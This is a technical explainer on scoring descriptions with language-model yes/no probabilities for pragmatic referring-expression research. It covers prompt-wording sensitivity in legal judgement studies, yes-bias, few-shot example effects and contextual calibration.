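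Another reason for caution is that each labelled set comes from a single scene. The assembled sets contain only 71 and 86 different descriptions, each paired with seven objects. Jian and Siddharth do not say how many people did the labelling or how often they agreed. The labels are also only "true" or "false", so the test shows only which side of a threshold a score falls on, and scores of 0.65 and 0.99 count as equally correct.

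### Where each method goes wrong

The model erred more often on assembled descriptions that used "thing". Half of the true pairs in each set contain that word. If all the true pairs rejected under the three-example prompt were "thing" pairs, the model accepted 34 of 56 "thing" pairs (61%) in the first set and 30 of 56 (54%) in the second. These are lower bounds, since some of the rejected pairs may have used other descriptions.

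Jian and Siddharth do not explain the difficulty. The prompt may be partly responsible, as none of its three examples contains "thing". The model may also have been responding to how people normally talk. In *Evaluating algorithms for the Generation of Referring Expressions using a balanced corpus*, Gatt, van der Sluis and van Deemter report that 93.5% of the furniture descriptions in TUNA named the type of object, even though the experiment was designed so that nobody needed the type to identify a target. "A grey thing" is therefore an unusual way to describe a grey desk, although it is literally true of one. If this is why the model rejected such phrases, the ratio was partly measuring naturalness, which is supposed to be part of the model of the speaker and not of the meaning function.

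The model's tendency towards "No" did not extend to the second model-written set, where it accepted every true pair and about one in 13 of the pairs it accepted was false. A single threshold of 0.6 was therefore too strict for one kind of description and too lenient for another.

The rule made only one to three errors in each model-written set, on phrasings such as "not facing forwards". The low count mostly reflects the data, because Llama was asked for the fewest possible words and seldom produced descriptions that the rule misread. The rule would fail more often in a conversation with longer sentences, where Jian and Siddharth expect the language model to be more useful. They also think a better prompt or a stronger model would improve the ratio's accuracy.

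### Does the model choose words as an RSA speaker would?

To test whether a language model chooses descriptions pragmatically, Jian and Siddharth compared its preferences with those of the RSA speaker, once with the ratio as the meaning function M and once with the rule. They measured the language model's preference for a description as the probability of the whole description after a prompt that lists the scene and names the target. This is the product of the probabilities of the description's tokens, each given the tokens before it.

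Jian's thesis gives an example of the comparison with the rule as M. The target is a large grey desk that faces forwards.

| Description | Language model's probability | RSA speaker's score |
|---|---|---|
| "a grey thing" | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.033 |
| "a grey thing facing forwards" | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.014 |
| "a large desk" | 6.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0.011 |
| "a grey thing facing to the left" | 1.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 0 |

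The RSA scores match a scene with one grey object and three large desks. A literal listener who hears "a grey thing" finds the target with probability 1, and one who hears "a large desk" finds it with probability 1/3. The phrases are equally long, so "a grey thing" scores three times as high. The language model also ranks "a grey thing" first and the false description last, but it ranks "a large desk" above "a grey thing facing forwards".

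The scores fit the speaker's formula exactly if the study measured length, |u|, as the number of characters, including spaces. Under this measure, the RSA speaker prefers "a tiny desk" to "a small desk" because "tiny" is one letter shorter. Some disagreement between the language model and RSA could therefore come from the number of letters in a word.

Jian and Siddharth computed two correlations for each game and averaged each across games. Pearson's correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to a straight-line relationship, and Spearman's compares only their rank order. Both run from −1 to 1.

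| Descriptions | Meaning function in RSA | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled | Ratio | 0.465 | 0.253 |
| Assembled | Rule | 0.491 | 0.460 |
| Model-written | Ratio | 0.139 | 0.086 |
| Model-written | Rule | 0.138 | 0.059 |
| All | Ratio | 0.291 | 0.606 |
| All | Rule | 0.303 | 0.736 |

The Spearman correlations for all descriptions are high mostly because they combine the two kinds, and they are much lower for either kind alone. The language model gives its own descriptions high probabilities because beam search selected them for that reason. RSA also tends to score them above the assembled ones, most of which describe some other object in the scene. In the labelled scenes, only 16 of the 71 or 86 assembled descriptions are true of any given target. A ranking can therefore agree well with RSA by putting plausible descriptions of the target above false ones, even if it orders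 the true ones at random.

The evidence is weak for the pragmatic part of the task, which is choosing among true descriptions. For the model-written descriptions alone, the Spearman correlation is below 0.1 with either meaning function. Jian and Siddharth conclude that the model can distinguish the two kinds of description but cannot reliably rank its own descriptions by how well they communicate.

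The choice of meaning function barely affects the Pearson correlations, but the Spearman correlations are higher with the rule than with the ratio for the assembled descriptions (0.460 against 0.253) and for all descriptions together (0.736 against 0.606). This is probably because the rule gives every false description exactly 0, so they all tie, while the ratio gives each a slightly different small value. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so these tiny differences affect it much more than they affect Pearson's.

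The main results used α = 1. Jian and Siddharth tried five other values between 0.2 and 3.0 and found no strong agreement at any of them. Changing α could not have changed the rankings within a game, because raising every score to the same positive power keeps them in the same order.

### The thesis and the paper reach different conclusions

Jian's thesis had used a different model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which handles images as well as text and builds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its labelled sets were slightly larger, with 2,072 pairs in each model-written set and 504 and 609 in the assembled ones. The threshold for three examples was 0.5.

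| | Thesis | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy, three examples | 97% | 97.3% |
| Mean accuracy, six examples | 95% | 96.7% |
| Mean accuracy, rule | 100% | 99.9% |
| Recall on model-written sets, three examples | 0.92 and 0.89 | 0.988 and 1.000 |
| Recall on assembled sets, three examples | 0.81 and 0.71 | 0.804 and 0.768 |
| Pearson, all descriptions (ratio, rule) | 0.148, 0.202 | 0.291, 0.303 |
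| Spearman, all descriptions (ratio, rule) | 0.329, 0.415 | 0.606, 0.736 |

Both models missed at least a fifth of the true assembled descriptions, so the weakness was not specific to one model, though the two are closely related. The correlations changed far more than the accuracy. Some of that change may come from the descriptions, since the thesis reports 298,200 model-written descriptions and 129,000 assembled ones, while the paper reports 88,310 model-written and 298,200 assembled.

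The thesis reports lower correlations than the paper but interprets them more favourably, with Jian concluding that the language model "generally behaves as a pragmatic speaker". The paper finds no clear evidence that language models are good pragmatic speakers. Neither document gives a minimum correlation that would count as pragmatic behaviour. Human speakers' scores would provide a standard. TUNA contains a human description for the original target of every scene, but the study did not use these descriptions, and Jian and Siddharth leave comparison with people to future work.

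Research on newer models has mixed results. *On the Same Wavelength?* found that state-of-the-art models interpreted clues well in its party game and smaller ones did not, which is a reason not to generalise from an 8-billion-parameter model. But *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that modern models for images and text still add unnecessary details when they refer to objects and often fail to single out the right one. *Assertion and Belief* asked 12 models what a speaker could say in a given situation and, separately, what situation a speaker might be in, given what they said. If the models as listeners reasoned about the speaker in the way RSA describes, their answers to the two questions should match, but they did not.

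## How question wording and answer labels change the score

Jian and Siddharth used only one wording, "Does the description apply to the object?" They could also have asked whether the description fails to apply, whether the model agrees that it applies, or which of two lettered statements is correct. These changes don't affect the furniture, so they shouldn't affect the degree of truth, but in practice rewording a question can move the ratio far enough to reverse the verdict.

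The most detailed evidence comes from law. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models about 138 insurance disputes, wording the question in nine ways. A model almost never gave the same verdict on a dispute under all nine wordings.

### What a consistent judge would do

Suppose the question "Is the desk red, yes or no?" produces a ratio of 0.9. If the model judges consistently, other versions of the question should produce the ratios in this table.

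| Change | New version | Ratio from a consistent judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer order | Is the desk red, no or yes? | 0.9 |
| Negation | Is the desk not red, yes or no? | 0.1 |
| Agreement | Do you agree that the desk is red? | 0.9 |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree that the desk is red? | 0.1 |
| Lettered options | A. The desk is red. B. The desk is not red. | 0.9 for A |
| Flipped options | A. The desk is not red. B. The desk is red. | 0.1 for A |
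| Formatting | The original question with a different line break, capital letter or colon | 0.9 |

For the lettered versions, the ratio is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)). A consistent judge's log-odds either stay at the original 2.2 or change sign to −2.2.

The rule for negation should hold even in borderline cases, such as a brick-coloured desk that somebody might refuse to call either "red" or "not red". A judge who must choose between two answers and finds the case evenly balanced should score about 0.5 on both questions, which satisfies the rule.

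### A yes-bias as a shift in the log-odds

Some models favour "Yes" whatever the question. The simplest way to describe such a yes-bias is as a constant b added to the log-odds:

ℓ = t + b

Here t is the log-odds that the content alone would produce. If b is negative, the model has a no-bias. When b is 1, the odds of "Yes" are e (about 2.7) times what they should be, which changes the ratio as follows:

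| Ratio without the bias | Ratio with b = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 |

The high score barely changes, but the low score rises to two and a half times its original value. A yes-bias therefore mainly distorts the scores of false descriptions, and a researcher who checks only true ones could easily miss it.

Users can create this kind of bias on purpose, because some commercial interfaces let them add a constant to the logit of a chosen token. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use this setting to test whether a hidden ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. Their algebra also applies to unintended bias. A model with a yes-bias of 1 prefers "Yes" whenever its unbiased ratio would be above 0.27, which has the same effect on verdicts as lowering the threshold from 0.5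 to 0.27. Changing the temperature cannot correct this, because it never moves a ratio across 0.5.

A single question can't show whether a model is biased towards the word "Yes" or towards a particular conclusion. A model that answers "Yes" whenever it is asked whether an insurance claim is covered might favour the word, or it might interpret policies generously. Negating the question distinguishes the two, because a model that interprets policies generously should switch to "No".

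### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

American judges often interpret a legal text by its ordinary meaning, which is how most English speakers would understand it. In two opinions from 2024, the federal judge Kevin Newsom reported asking language models what "landscaping" and "physically restrained" ordinarily mean. He reasoned that the models had learned from a vast range of everyday writing. Purushothama and colleagues wanted to know whether such answers are stable and whether they match what people think.

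The researchers took their 138 scenarios from an earlier study of human judgments by Brandon Waldon and colleagues. In one scenario, Steve's car insurance covers accessories "while in or on the car", and a minor accident damages his GPS system. The model reads a description of the policy and the accident, then answers whether the insurance covers the claim, considering how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory". The researchers added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES", did the same for "no", and took the answer with the larger total as the verdict. The verdict is therefore "yes" when the ratio is above 0.5 and "no" when it is below.

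The 15 models are GPT-2, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They are old by current standards and none is a reasoning model, so the results don't show how well the best models of 2026 would do. The conditions are closer to those of the furniture test.

The models showed strong biases even with the plainest wording, "yes or no?". The table shows how many of the 138 claims each model judged to be covered, before and after instruction tuning. For comparison, most people said "covered" for 84 of the claims.

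| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 138 | 138 |
| Llama 3B | 127 | 53 |
| Llama 8B | 80 | 0 |
| Llama 70B | 28 | 59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 70 | 53 |
| Gemma 7B | 39 | 131 |

Six of the 15 models gave the same verdict in at least 127 scenarios (92%). Four favoured "covered" and two favoured "not covered". Purushothama and colleagues compare them to stopped clocks, which are right only by coincidence. Instruction tuning shifted some models towards "Yes" and others away from it, so a tuned model will not necessarily lean towards "Yes".

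The instruction-tuned Llama 8B, which rejected every claim, is either the model Jian and Siddharth used or a closely related one. A bias toward answering "no" could help explain why their model rejected about a fifth of the true assembled descriptions. The comparison is loose, though, because their prompt included few-shot examples and the insurance prompts did not.

### What happened when the wording changed

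The next table shows how often each wording produced the opposite of the majority verdict across all nine wordings for the same model and scenario, calculated from the published counts. Each wording has 2,070 verdicts, one for each model and scenario pair.

| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Verdicts against the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
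| Is John not covered? | No | 24% |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | B | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | A | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |

Reversing the order of "yes" and "no" did relatively little harm. Negating the question did more, especially when it also asked about agreement. Verdicts on "Do you disagree that John is covered?" went against the majority more often than they matched it. Many of the models may have answered much as if the question were "Do you agree?".

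Overall, 32% of the verdicts went against the majority. (Purushothama and colleagues print a total of 4,975 such verdicts, but the rows of their table add up to 5,974, as do their separate counts for each model.)

Only nine of the 2,070 pairs had the same verdict under all nine wordings, and coin tosses would have produced about eight. But unanimity is a strict measure, because one question that a model regularly misreads is enough to prevent it. GPT-4 was unanimous in only five of the 138 scenarios, yet it gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings in 125 of them (91%), compared with the 18% expected from coin tosses.

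Four wordings accounted for 67% of the minority verdicts: the two "disagree" questions, agreement with a negated statement, and the wording that listed "covered" as the first option. Without these four wordings, the verdicts on 34% of the pairs were unanimous. The unanimous share was 67% for GPT-4 and 15% for the instruction-tuned Llama 70B.

Some of these failures look like a plain yes-bias. When Llama 70B was asked to agree or disagree with "John is not covered" instead of "John is covered", the share of "covered" verdicts changed by 44 percentage points in the base version and by 46 in the instruction-tuned version. The tuned version overwhelmingly agreed with the negated statement too, which counts as a "not covered" verdict. Purushothama and colleagues cite earlier research in which requests for agreement influenced models' answers.

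The published counts for Llama 1B, the smallest instruction-tuned model, closely fit a pattern of extreme bias, though they don't list its individual answers. A judge that ignored the scenario and always answered "Yes", or "B" when the options had letters, would say "covered" under five wordings and "not covered" under four. Llama 1B split five to four in 129 of the 138 scenarios. With the four most troublesome wordings removed, such a judge would split four to one, as Llama 1B did in 125 scenarios.

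A yes-bias cannot explain every failure. Under some negated wordings, scenarios that more people considered covered received lower scores for "covered". This happened with the instruction-tuned Llama 70B, and with GPT-4 when the question asked about disagreement with a negated statement. A constant shift toward yes would keep the scenarios in the same order, but overlooking the word "not" would reverse it. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people also find it difficult to disagree with a negated statement. They had no human answers to the nine wordings, so their study doesn't show how much more consistent people would have been.

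### How closely the scores followed human opinion

The earlier study by Waldon and colleagues collected about 30 judgments per scenario, from more than 1,300 people in total. Participants could answer "yes", "no" or "can't decide". Purushothama and colleagues compared the share of "yes" answers with the difference P(covered) − P(not covered). For each model and wording, they fitted a straight line and calculated R², the proportion of the variation in human opinion that the line accounts for.

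An appendix repeats the comparison with other formulas. The next table gives results for six of the models, each with the wording that best fitted human opinion. Accuracy is the share of scenarios in which the difference predicted the human majority, using a threshold the researchers set from the human data.

| Model | R², difference | R², P(covered) alone | R², ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
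| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 70B, base | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 69% |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 64% |

The fourth formula divides the difference by P(covered) + P(not covered). This equals 2r − 1, where r is the ratio for "covered", so it fits a straight line exactly as well as the ratio does. The choice of formula made little difference for any model, although P(covered) alone never did better than the ratio. That is consistent with the case for normalising, but the test is limited because R² doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same factor or shifted by the same amount. Either change would matter if the scores were used directly as degrees of truth.

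GPT-4 was 83% accurate, compared with 61% for a program that always says "covered". Purushothama and colleagues consider one error in six cases unacceptable for a court. They also describe a study of real American cases by Eric Martínez, in which GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the cases, or 83% when the majority was clear. Martínez drew a more favourable conclusion because professional judges had not matched lay opinion any better.

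GPT-4's scores were also more extreme than human opinion. On the fitted line, a GPT-4 probability of 100% for "covered" corresponds to about 80% of people giving that answer, and a probability of 0% corresponds to about 30%.

Some of the mismatch between people and models may come from differences in the questions they were asked. People read the policy and said whether it covered the claim, while the models' prompt drew attention to a particular phrase. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an internal source. Only 17% of people said "covered", but GPT-4's ratio for "covered" was at least 0.92. Its prompt asked how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub is probably an internal source, but people may have rejected the claim because paint isn't water.

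Each scenario had only 30 answers, which could have lowered the models' scores. An evenly divided population would often produce a result of 40% or 60% in a sample that size, so even a perfect measure of opinion would not reach an R² of 1. Other features could have raised the scores. The table reports only each model's best wording, and the scenarios had been public since 2023, so every model except GPT-2 may have seen them in training.

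### Whether the scoring exaggerates the problem

Researchers disagree about how to measure sensitivity to wording. Jonathan Choi, a legal scholar, had a language model write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes and found that the relative probability of the two answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal paper, objects that Choi reports the spread of the scores but not how often the verdict changes, which is what matters in law. The objection has some force, since ratios of 0.90 and 0.99 have very different log-odds (2.2 and 4.6) but lead to the same verdict.

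Purushothama and colleagues counted changes of verdict and found many. Their nine wordings have almost the same meaning, whereas some of Choi's paraphrases changed the text more. But counting verdicts can exaggerate instability too. Under the plain question, Ministral 8B's probabilities for the two verdicts stayed between about 0.2 and 0.6 in every scenario. When scores are this close together, a modest shift can reverse many verdicts. Scores can still be informative after such a shift. When the instruction-tuned Llama 70B had to agree or disagree that a claim was not covered, nearly all of its verdicts were "not covered", but its scores still tracked human opinion weakly (R² = 0.26). A different threshold would have recovered some of the correct verdicts.

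The first-token method could also contribute to the inconsistency, since *Look at the Text* found that written answers were more stable than first-token answers. To check this, Purushothama and colleagues read all 1,242 replies from the base Llama 70B. The first-token verdict matched the written one in 1,217 of them, so switching to written answers would have removed very little of this model's inconsistency. The researchers did not repeat the check on the instruction-tuned models, where earlier studies had found larger discrepancies between the two kinds of answer.

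If a program accepts or rejects descriptions at a threshold, its user needs to know how many verdicts reverse when the question wording or answer labels change. Anyone who uses the ratio as a meaning function also needs to know how much the ratio varies, even when no verdict reverses.

### Evidence from newer models

Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider continued this research in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). They collected new human judgments on similar scenarios and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning, using fewer wordings. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes of wording, but its answers still did not correlate well enough with human judgment. Stability alone is therefore not evidence of accuracy, because a model can misread a policy in the same way under every wording.

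Reasoning does not guarantee stable answers on other legal tasks. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models on constitutional reasoning and found that logically irrelevant features of the problems heavily influenced the models, including those that reason. Across 196,000 evaluations, fewer than 70% of the answers were correct. Open reasoning models did worse than some medium-sized models without reasoning. Constitutional problems require more than deciding whether a phrase fits a situation, so the results may not carry over to simple truth judgments.

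Models also differ in how much wording affects them. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* gave three frontier models legal problems described in the language of an expert, a calm layperson and a distressed layperson. It changed only the description of the situation and kept the question and scoring the same. The size of the effect depended on the model and the area of law, and the smallest effect was almost zero. A researcher therefore has to test how wording affects the model that will supply the ratio.

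A reasoning model can give different answers to the same prompt, which makes the effect of wording harder to measure. Purushothama and colleagues cite a study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which commercial reasoning models gave different answers to identical legal questions. Isolating the effect of wording therefore requires running each prompt several times and comparing the variation within each wording to the variation between wordings. The insurance study avoided this problem by reading probabilities directly at a temperature of 0.

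### Cancelling a bias by asking twice

If the bias is constant, a question and its negation are enough to remove it. The plain question gives log-odds of t + b. The negated question gives −t + b, because the content now favours the opposite answer while the bias still favours "Yes". Therefore,

t = (ℓ_plain − ℓ_negated) / 2

b = (ℓ_plain + ℓ_negated) / 2

Suppose that "Is the desk red?" has a ratio of 0.90 and "Is the desk not red?" has a ratio of 0.30. A consistent judge would give the negated question 0.10. The log-odds are 2.20 and −0.85, so t is 1.52 and b is 0.67. The corrected ratio is 0.82.

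The same method works for lettered answers. Plaud and colleagues have models answer with one of two single-token labels, such as A and B. If a model favours A by b in log-odds, the log-odds of "true" are t + b when A means "true" and t − b when B does, where t is the unbiased value. Asking both ways and averaging the log-odds gives t. Averaging the log-odds works better than averaging the ratios. For example, with an unbiased ratio of 0.90 and a letter bias of 1, the two versions give ratios of 0.96 and 0.77. Averaging their log-odds recovers 0.90, while averaging the ratios gives 0.86.

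Asking each question only once, and choosing at random which letter means "true", takes less computation. The bias then raises about half of the log-odds and lowers the other half, so it averages out over a large set of questions, but each score is still wrong by b. Random assignment is therefore suitable for estimating a model's average performance. For a meaning function, which needs an accurate score for every description and object, the second question is worth asking.

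Both corrections assume that the model understands each version of the question. If it overlooks "not", a red desk might score 0.90 on the plain question and 0.88 on the negated one. The formulas would then give a corrected ratio of 0.53 and a bias of 2.1, making a correct judgment look almost evenly split. Before averaging, one should test each wording on cases with known answers and discard any that the model reliably gets backwards. Taking the majority verdict over all nine insurance wordings would be a poor substitute, because four of them caused most of the disagreement.

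The size of the bias may also vary from case to case. Purushothama and colleagues measured how far each wording moved the probabilities from those under the plain question, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). For the instruction-tuned Gemma, the lettered options moved them by 0.78 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 across scenarios. For GPT-4, disagreement with a negated statement moved them by 0.56 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.30. This scale doesn't measure log-odds directly, so the variation doesn't prove that GPT-4's bias changed, but it is a good reason to estimate b separately for each description and object instead of subtracting one constant from every score. Researchers should also choose the wordings before they see the results, so that they can't pick the ones that suit their case.

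## How few-shot examples shift the judgement

Changing the solved examples above a question can move the ratio as much as rewording the question does. Jian and Siddharth's prompt has three of these few-shot examples. They lead the model to continue with "Yes" or "No" instead of a sentence, show what counts as true or false, and set an expectation about how often the answer is "Yes". Editing one example can change all of these effects, which makes it hard to tell why a score changed.

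In her thesis, Jian stresses that the examples are meant to establish a fixed template for the output. A clear template should reduce the residual mass, but three solved examples did not always do so in the prompts that Müller and colleagues tested.

If a judge treated the few-shot examples as a random sample of the cases to come, three "Yes" examples and one "No" would triple the odds of "Yes". That would add 1.10 to the log-odds and raise a score of 0.50 to 0.75. This shift might help a classifier if three-quarters of its cases were positive, but it is an error in a meaning function, because whether "the red one" is true of a chair doesn't depend on how many other descriptions are true.

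### What the three furniture examples teach

The first two examples describe a green sofa facing left and differ only in the colour of the actual sofa. The green sofa gets "Yes" although the description leaves out its size, so omitting the size is acceptable. The grey sofa gets "No" although its type and direction match, so a wrong colour alone makes a description false. In the third example, "A fan." gets "Yes", so a bare noun can count as a true description.

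None of the three few-shot examples has a description that gives the wrong size, type or direction, or one that uses "thing" instead of naming the type of furniture. Two of the three answers, including the last, are "Yes", but only about a fifth of the pairs in the assembled test sets are true.

The missing "thing" may have caused the errors on such phrases, but this is only a hypothesis, and the oddness of the phrases could be the cause instead. The surplus of "Yes" answers explains the errors less well, because it should have made the model too lenient, and the model mostly erred by rejecting true assembled descriptions. The examples could still have biased the model towards "Yes" if something else biased it more strongly towards "No".

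An ablation, in which one changes a single feature of the prompt and keeps the rest, could test these ideas on the same 1,099 assembled pairs:

| Change to the prompt | What it tests | Expected result if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "A fan." with "A thing." | The missing word | Log-odds rise mainly for true "thing" pairs |
| Move the grey sofa to the end | The final "Yes" | Log-odds fall for all pairs |
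| Add "A fan." with a desk ("No") or with another fan ("Yes") | The balance of answers | Log-odds are lower for all pairs after the added "No" |

The six-example prompt can't settle the matter, because it changed the number and the content of the examples together.

### Early experiments with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers noticed that the examples in a prompt affected its accuracy. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four solved examples and had it label film reviews as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of examples and tried every order of each. Reordering the examples could move the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

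"Calibrate Before Use" traced much of the variation in few-shot answers to two biases. The model favoured the answer that was more common in the examples (majority label bias) and the answer nearest the end of the prompt (recency bias). Recency bias could outweigh majority label bias. After three positive examples and a final negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative, though half were positive.

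Usually, the scores simply shifted. For one prompt, the model gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, but raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%. Jian and Siddharth's best thresholds, 0.6 and 0.8, were also above 0.5. A similar shift could be the reason, though they did not measure one.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four balanced examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of various sizes. A good order for one model was often a bad one for another. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. Larger models gave steadier accuracy only on some tasks. For the largest GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

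Correct labels in the examples had only a small effect on performance. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, each with two scoring methods, on 26 datasets, normally with 16 examples per prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. When the models predicted labels directly, as a yes-or-no judge does, using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points more than using random labels from the right set. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered performance substantially too.

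These results suggest that the furniture examples may have taught the model more about the format and the kind of text to expect than about where to draw the line between true and untrue statements. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of the models that predicted labels directly were hardly better than chance on many classification datasets, so wrong labels could not lower their accuracy much. Random labels also don't teach a model a consistent wrong rule.

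Later studies reversed the labels consistently, with mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot learn the reversal. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model tested, including two with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, could learn it on some tasks. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) swapped "yes" and "no" in examples about coin flips, among other tests, and found that an 8-billion-parameter model could adopt reversed labels when it reasoned step by step. A mislabelled furniture example may therefore affect a model's judgement.

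### Balance and order in newer models

The recent test closest to the furniture prompt uses a closely related model. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched reference answers, taking whichever of "Yes" and "No" had the higher logit as the verdict. For each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA, they kept 200 answers fixed and changed only the four examples shown to the judge. Two people also judged every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements. Under this human standard, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were acceptable.

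| Answers in the examples | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Yes, 3 No | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (first set) | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| 2 Yes, 2 No (second set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| 3 Yes, 1 No | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |

Using more "Yes" than "No" examples pushed the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate, but using more "No" examples did not lower it. The balance hardly changed the total number of errors. On NExT-QA, the judge made 73 errors with three "Yes" examples and 69 or 82 with balanced ones. Balanced examples made wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the overall rate, but did not make individual verdicts reliable.

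Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards "Yes", so "No" examples had to overcome this lean first. Their figures give little support for this explanation, since acceptance with balanced examples averaged half a point below the human rate. They did not record the log-odds, which would have shown whether the "No" examples moved the scores without changing verdicts. Only one set had a "Yes" surplus, and it had a different mix of question types, so the one-sided pattern may not be general. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read medical images gave more positive diagnoses as the share of positive examples rose, and the relationship was nearly linear.

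Few-shot examples seem to bias larger models and instruction-tuned ones less. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found a weaker majority bias in both on a two-way sentiment task with four examples. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also found that instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to their prompts than base models. Adding one example to a prompt that had none substantially reduced this sensitivity, so leaving the examples out may not solve the problem.

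The order of the examples still matters, but usually much less than it did in 2021. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, mostly small, on ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy was about 2.0 percentage points between orders and 2.3 between sets. Llama 3 8B was less stable, at 2.8 and 3.9 points, and GPT-5 nano was at 2.3 and 2.0. These figures measure accuracy, so the scores themselves could have varied more.

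For stronger models, the effect of example order appears to depend on how open-ended the task is. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reordered examples for Google's Gemini Pro and Flash. Reordering changed at most 0.5% of results on school mathematics, but 32% to 54% on programming. The paper's explanation is that a mathematics problem has a single correct answer, while many different programs can do the same job. By analogy, clear-cut truth judgements might be stable and borderline ones less so.

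Earlier answers in a conversation can also shift a model's judgement. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, yes-or-no questions about code, comments and meals, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges in the same conversation. The most common answer changed in 15% of the comparisons, and the average shift was about twice as large when the model had been very uncertain without the earlier exchanges. Past answers in a chat are not quite few-shot examples, but it is safer to score each description in a fresh prompt, especially if borderline scores matter.

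### When more examples hurt

More examples do not reliably improve the judgement. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) reports that too many examples made some models worse at classifying software requirements. The models tested included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

Examples can do more harm to reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that worked examples lowered accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions for every model tested, and that the loss grew as more were added. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) found the same steady decline in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Bare pairs of problem and answer, like the furniture examples, did the most harm. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025), by contrast, found that a single example gave most of its DeepSeek models their best or nearly best results on competition mathematics, and that further examples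 rarely helped. None of these studies tested models on whether a description fits an object, but their results are a good reason to test a reasoning model with zero examples and with one before copying a three-example prompt.

### Contextual calibration

If the examples shift every score by the same amount, one can measure the shift and remove it. Zhao and colleagues proposed doing this with an input that has no content, a method they call contextual calibration. For the furniture prompt, the steps would be:

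1. Keep the question and examples as they are, and write "N/A" in place of the description and the object.
2. Read the ratio and convert it to log-odds. With no content to judge, an unbiased model should score 0.5, which is log-odds of 0, so any other value is taken as bias.
3. Subtract these log-odds from those of every real case, and convert the results back to ratios.

Zhao and colleagues describe the correction as dividing each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input. With two answers, that is the same as subtracting the log-odds. Suppose "N/A" scores 0.75, which is log-odds of 1.10:

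| Original ratio | Original log-odds | Corrected log-odds | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | −1.10 | −2.20 | 0.10 |

The correction needs only one extra run per prompt, whereas asking a negated question needs one for every pair. Corrected scores may still not be calibrated in the statistical sense, which would mean that about 70% of the cases scored 0.7 are true.

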